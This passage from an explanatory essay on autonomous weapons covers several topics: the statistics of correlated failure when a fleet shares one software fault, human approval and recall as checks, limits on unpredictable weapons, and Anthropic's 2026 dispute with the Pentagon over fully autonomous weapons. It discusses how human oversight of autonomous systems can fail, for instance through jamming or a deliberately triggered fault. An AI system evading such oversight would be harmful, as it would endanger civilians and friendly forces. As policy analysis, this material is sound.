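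He also describes an American attack in Serbia in April 1999. An F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at the reported position of a radar and steered it using the picture from its infrared camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape showed a church and nothing anyone could positively identify as a radar.

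This is a good example of the judgement people can add, and it complicates Omand's argument about logs. The officer decided in seconds over enemy territory, and others could still check the decision afterwards from the recording. Militaries could have much of the accountability Omand wants by recording what people saw and decided.

But people do not always improve the result. Scharre writes that teams of people and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but that a person with only 30 to 60 seconds to play adds nothing and may introduce mistakes. The fair comparison for a drone hunting parked launchers is probably with a person who has the same software and time to look, while for a ship under attack by a swarm it may be with a person who has hardly any time.

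### One fault in a thousand aircraft

Suppose researchers solved all these problems and found that the machine made fewer mistakes on average. Scharre argues that it could still be more dangerous. Different people in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once, whereas aircraft with the same software can.

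Imagine 1,000 crews, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out a wrongful attack on any given day. On average they carry out one a day. The chance of exactly *k* wrongful attacks in a day is close to

e⁻¹ / *k*!

which gives a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of one, and only about a 0.06% chance of more than five. Now replace the crews with 1,000 aircraft that share a single fault. The fault does nothing on most days, but on one day in 1,000 it makes every aircraft carry out a wrongful attack.

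| | 1,000 independent crews | 1,000 aircraft with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful attacks per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with none | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with more than five | About 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrongful attacks on such a day | Nearly always six or seven | 1,000 |
| Chance of a whole year with none | Practically zero | 69% |

The bottom row is the most troubling case for comparing averages. After a year, the crews would have carried out about 365 wrongful attacks, and the aircraft would more likely than not have carried out none. An official seeing this would reasonably replace the remaining crews, which would make the bad day worse.

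How bad that day gets depends on how much damage the weapons can do before someone stops them. Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars and supposes that the same faulty software guides all of them:

- HARM is a missile that a pilot fires at a known or suspected radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes, so it has little chance to find a wrong target, and the pilot can stop firing more of them.
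- The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. Each one can hit only one wrong target, but its operators may be unable to recall those already in the air.
- A reusable drone that asks for approval before each shot can search for as long as a Harpy. If one missile goes astray, the operator can refuse the next.
- A reusable drone that does not ask could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

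If the 1,000 aircraft in the example each carried four missiles and never asked for approval, the bad day could bring 4,000 wrongful attacks. If each aircraft instead carried one weapon, the attacks were spread evenly over ten hours, and people noticed the fault and recalled the aircraft after half an hour, there would be about 50. That is one every 20 days on average, far fewer than the crews would carry out. A working data link could therefore make the fleet much safer than people, but jamming on the bad day could remove that advantage. An enemy who discovered the fault could also trigger it deliberately, and then one day in 1,000 would no longer be the right estimate.

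#### Are people really independent?

The example exaggerates the difference between people and machines. Crews share training, intelligence and orders, so a false report could send many of them to the same wrong place. Scharre himself cites an Army investigation that criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". The aircraft would not always fail together either, because a fault that appears only in snow would not affect those flying over desert.

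Still, people can question an order or a report that makes no sense. Scharre's example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five American nuclear missiles in September 1983. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve many more than five, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. One case does not show how many other officers would have done the same, but even if only some would, not everyone in the force would make the same mistake.

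Militaries can also give a fleet some of this variety. They could install each update on 50 aircraft a few weeks before the rest, or run two suppliers' programs on different halves of the fleet. If the two programs failed independently, failures would affect 500 aircraft on the worst likely day instead of 1,000, although such days would come about twice as often. The experiments with independently written programs suggest the benefit would be smaller, because such programs tend to fail on some of the same inputs.

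#### Does it matter if the mistakes come all at once?

Scharre argues that many failures together can have effects that scattered ones do not. By this reasoning, 1,000 wrongful attacks in one day could be worse than one a day for 1,000 days, even if the number of victims is the same. The two Patriot shootdowns did not change the course of the war in Iraq, but a fleet that attacked its own side might have. Wrongful attacks during a tense stand-off could start a war that neither government wanted. Arms Control Today's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* likewise warns of friendly fire at a pace no human force could match, and of weapons that make surprise attacks easier and crises less stable.

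An average could include these effects if it counted the deaths from wars that mistakes might start, but nobody can estimate such numbers well. Scharre recalls the physicist Richard Feynman's finding that people at NASA put the chance of losing a space shuttle anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones. An uncertainty that large would leave it unclear whether the fleet or the crews were safer. The fleet is 100 times safer than the crews on average if the shared fault strikes one day in 100,000, but ten times more dangerous if it strikes one day in 100. A year without a wrongful attack would make the higher rate unlikely, because a fleet with that rate would have less than a 3% chance of such a year. But a fleet whose fault strikes one day in 1,000, and which is therefore no safer than the crews, would still have about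 a one in three chance of going three years without a wrongful attack.

### Is unpredictability a reason for limits?

The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons treats unpredictability as a fault in itself, regardless of how many mistakes the weapons make. *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control* (Overton, 2026) raises a similar concern that militaries may soon be unable to understand or control the AI weapons they develop.

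Unpredictability is worth counting separately from the error rate because it makes mistakes harder to avoid. Suppose one weapon attacks wrongly on 1 mission in 100, always in fog, and another does so on 1 mission in 200 for reasons nobody has worked out. The second has the lower error rate, but a commander can avoid nearly all of the first weapon's mistakes by not launching it in fog, and has no similar way to avoid the second's. A commander who launches the first weapon also knows what risk they are taking, which matters if they are to be responsible for the result.

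Scharre thinks complex autonomous systems may behave predictably in most conditions, so calling them unpredictable is misleading, but nobody can be sure where those conditions end. This suggests limiting the target and the place so that the weapon stays well inside the conditions its users understand. In his view, militaries could already have used some autonomous weapons lawfully in 2016, against military vehicles or under the sea where no civilians were present, as long as they restricted the time and area enough.

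Such limits also reduce the damage from undiscovered faults. If each of the 1,000 aircraft has one weapon, and commanders confine them to open sea with only 20 within reach of a civilian ship at any time, a shared fault could cause at most about 20 attacks on civilians rather than 1,000. The limits don't make the fault less likely, and friendly warships could still be in danger.

Limits of this kind work best for objects such as radars and warships. Scharre doubts that fully autonomous weapons would have much military value against people. Attackers on foot move slowly enough for a person to approve each shot, so removing that person gains little and increases the risk to civilians. This gives some support to the Red Cross's other demand, a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people.

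The philosopher Robert Sparrow goes further in *Robots and respect*, which is partly a reply to Arkin. He supports tight limits on such weapons. He admits that the philosophical case for calling them evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but he finds it strong enough to justify prohibiting them. If he is right, a machine would be unacceptable even if it made fewer mistakes than any soldier.

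### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US government argued publicly about whether AI models like its Claude were good enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon already used Claude for intelligence analysis and planning. Liang reports that on 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth gave the company until a Friday in late February to provide full access, according to TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request*.

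The company's chief executive replied the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), Amodei (2026) wrote that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. He did not oppose the weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

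By Amodei's account, the department answered that it would contract only with companies that accepted any lawful use. He wrote that it threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its restrictions. He called the threats contradictory because they treated the company as a danger and its product as essential. On 4 March the department sent a letter confirming the label. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said that the company would challenge the label in court, and that the label applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

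Anthropic compared the software with trained troops, not with a perfect standard. But it published no error rates for either, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the models fell or on which tasks. Its claim also concerned large general-purpose models, so it offers little evidence about a Harpy or a small network that recognises one type of vehicle.

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" was about who decides how the military uses a model. A government can reasonably argue that a supplier should not choose which lawful operations its product supports, and Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the demand does not resolve the claim about reliability. Legal reviewers need error rates too, so the Pentagon's own tests and reviews would have to determine whether a model is reliable enough. Good tests and reviews could catch a model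 that is not ready, but if they are rushed, the supplier's refusal may be the only check left.

The research that Anthropic says it offered could have produced some of the missing numbers. Testers could give the same 1,000 simulated missions to experienced crews and to many copies of a model, then count the average number of wrong attacks and how often all the crews, or all the copies, failed on the same mission. Suppose each crew attacked wrongly on a different 30 missions, while every copy of the model attacked wrongly on the same ten. The model's error rate would be a third of the crews', but a whole fleet using it would fail together in those ten situations. If several manufacturers built their weapons around that model, all of those weapons could fail in them too.
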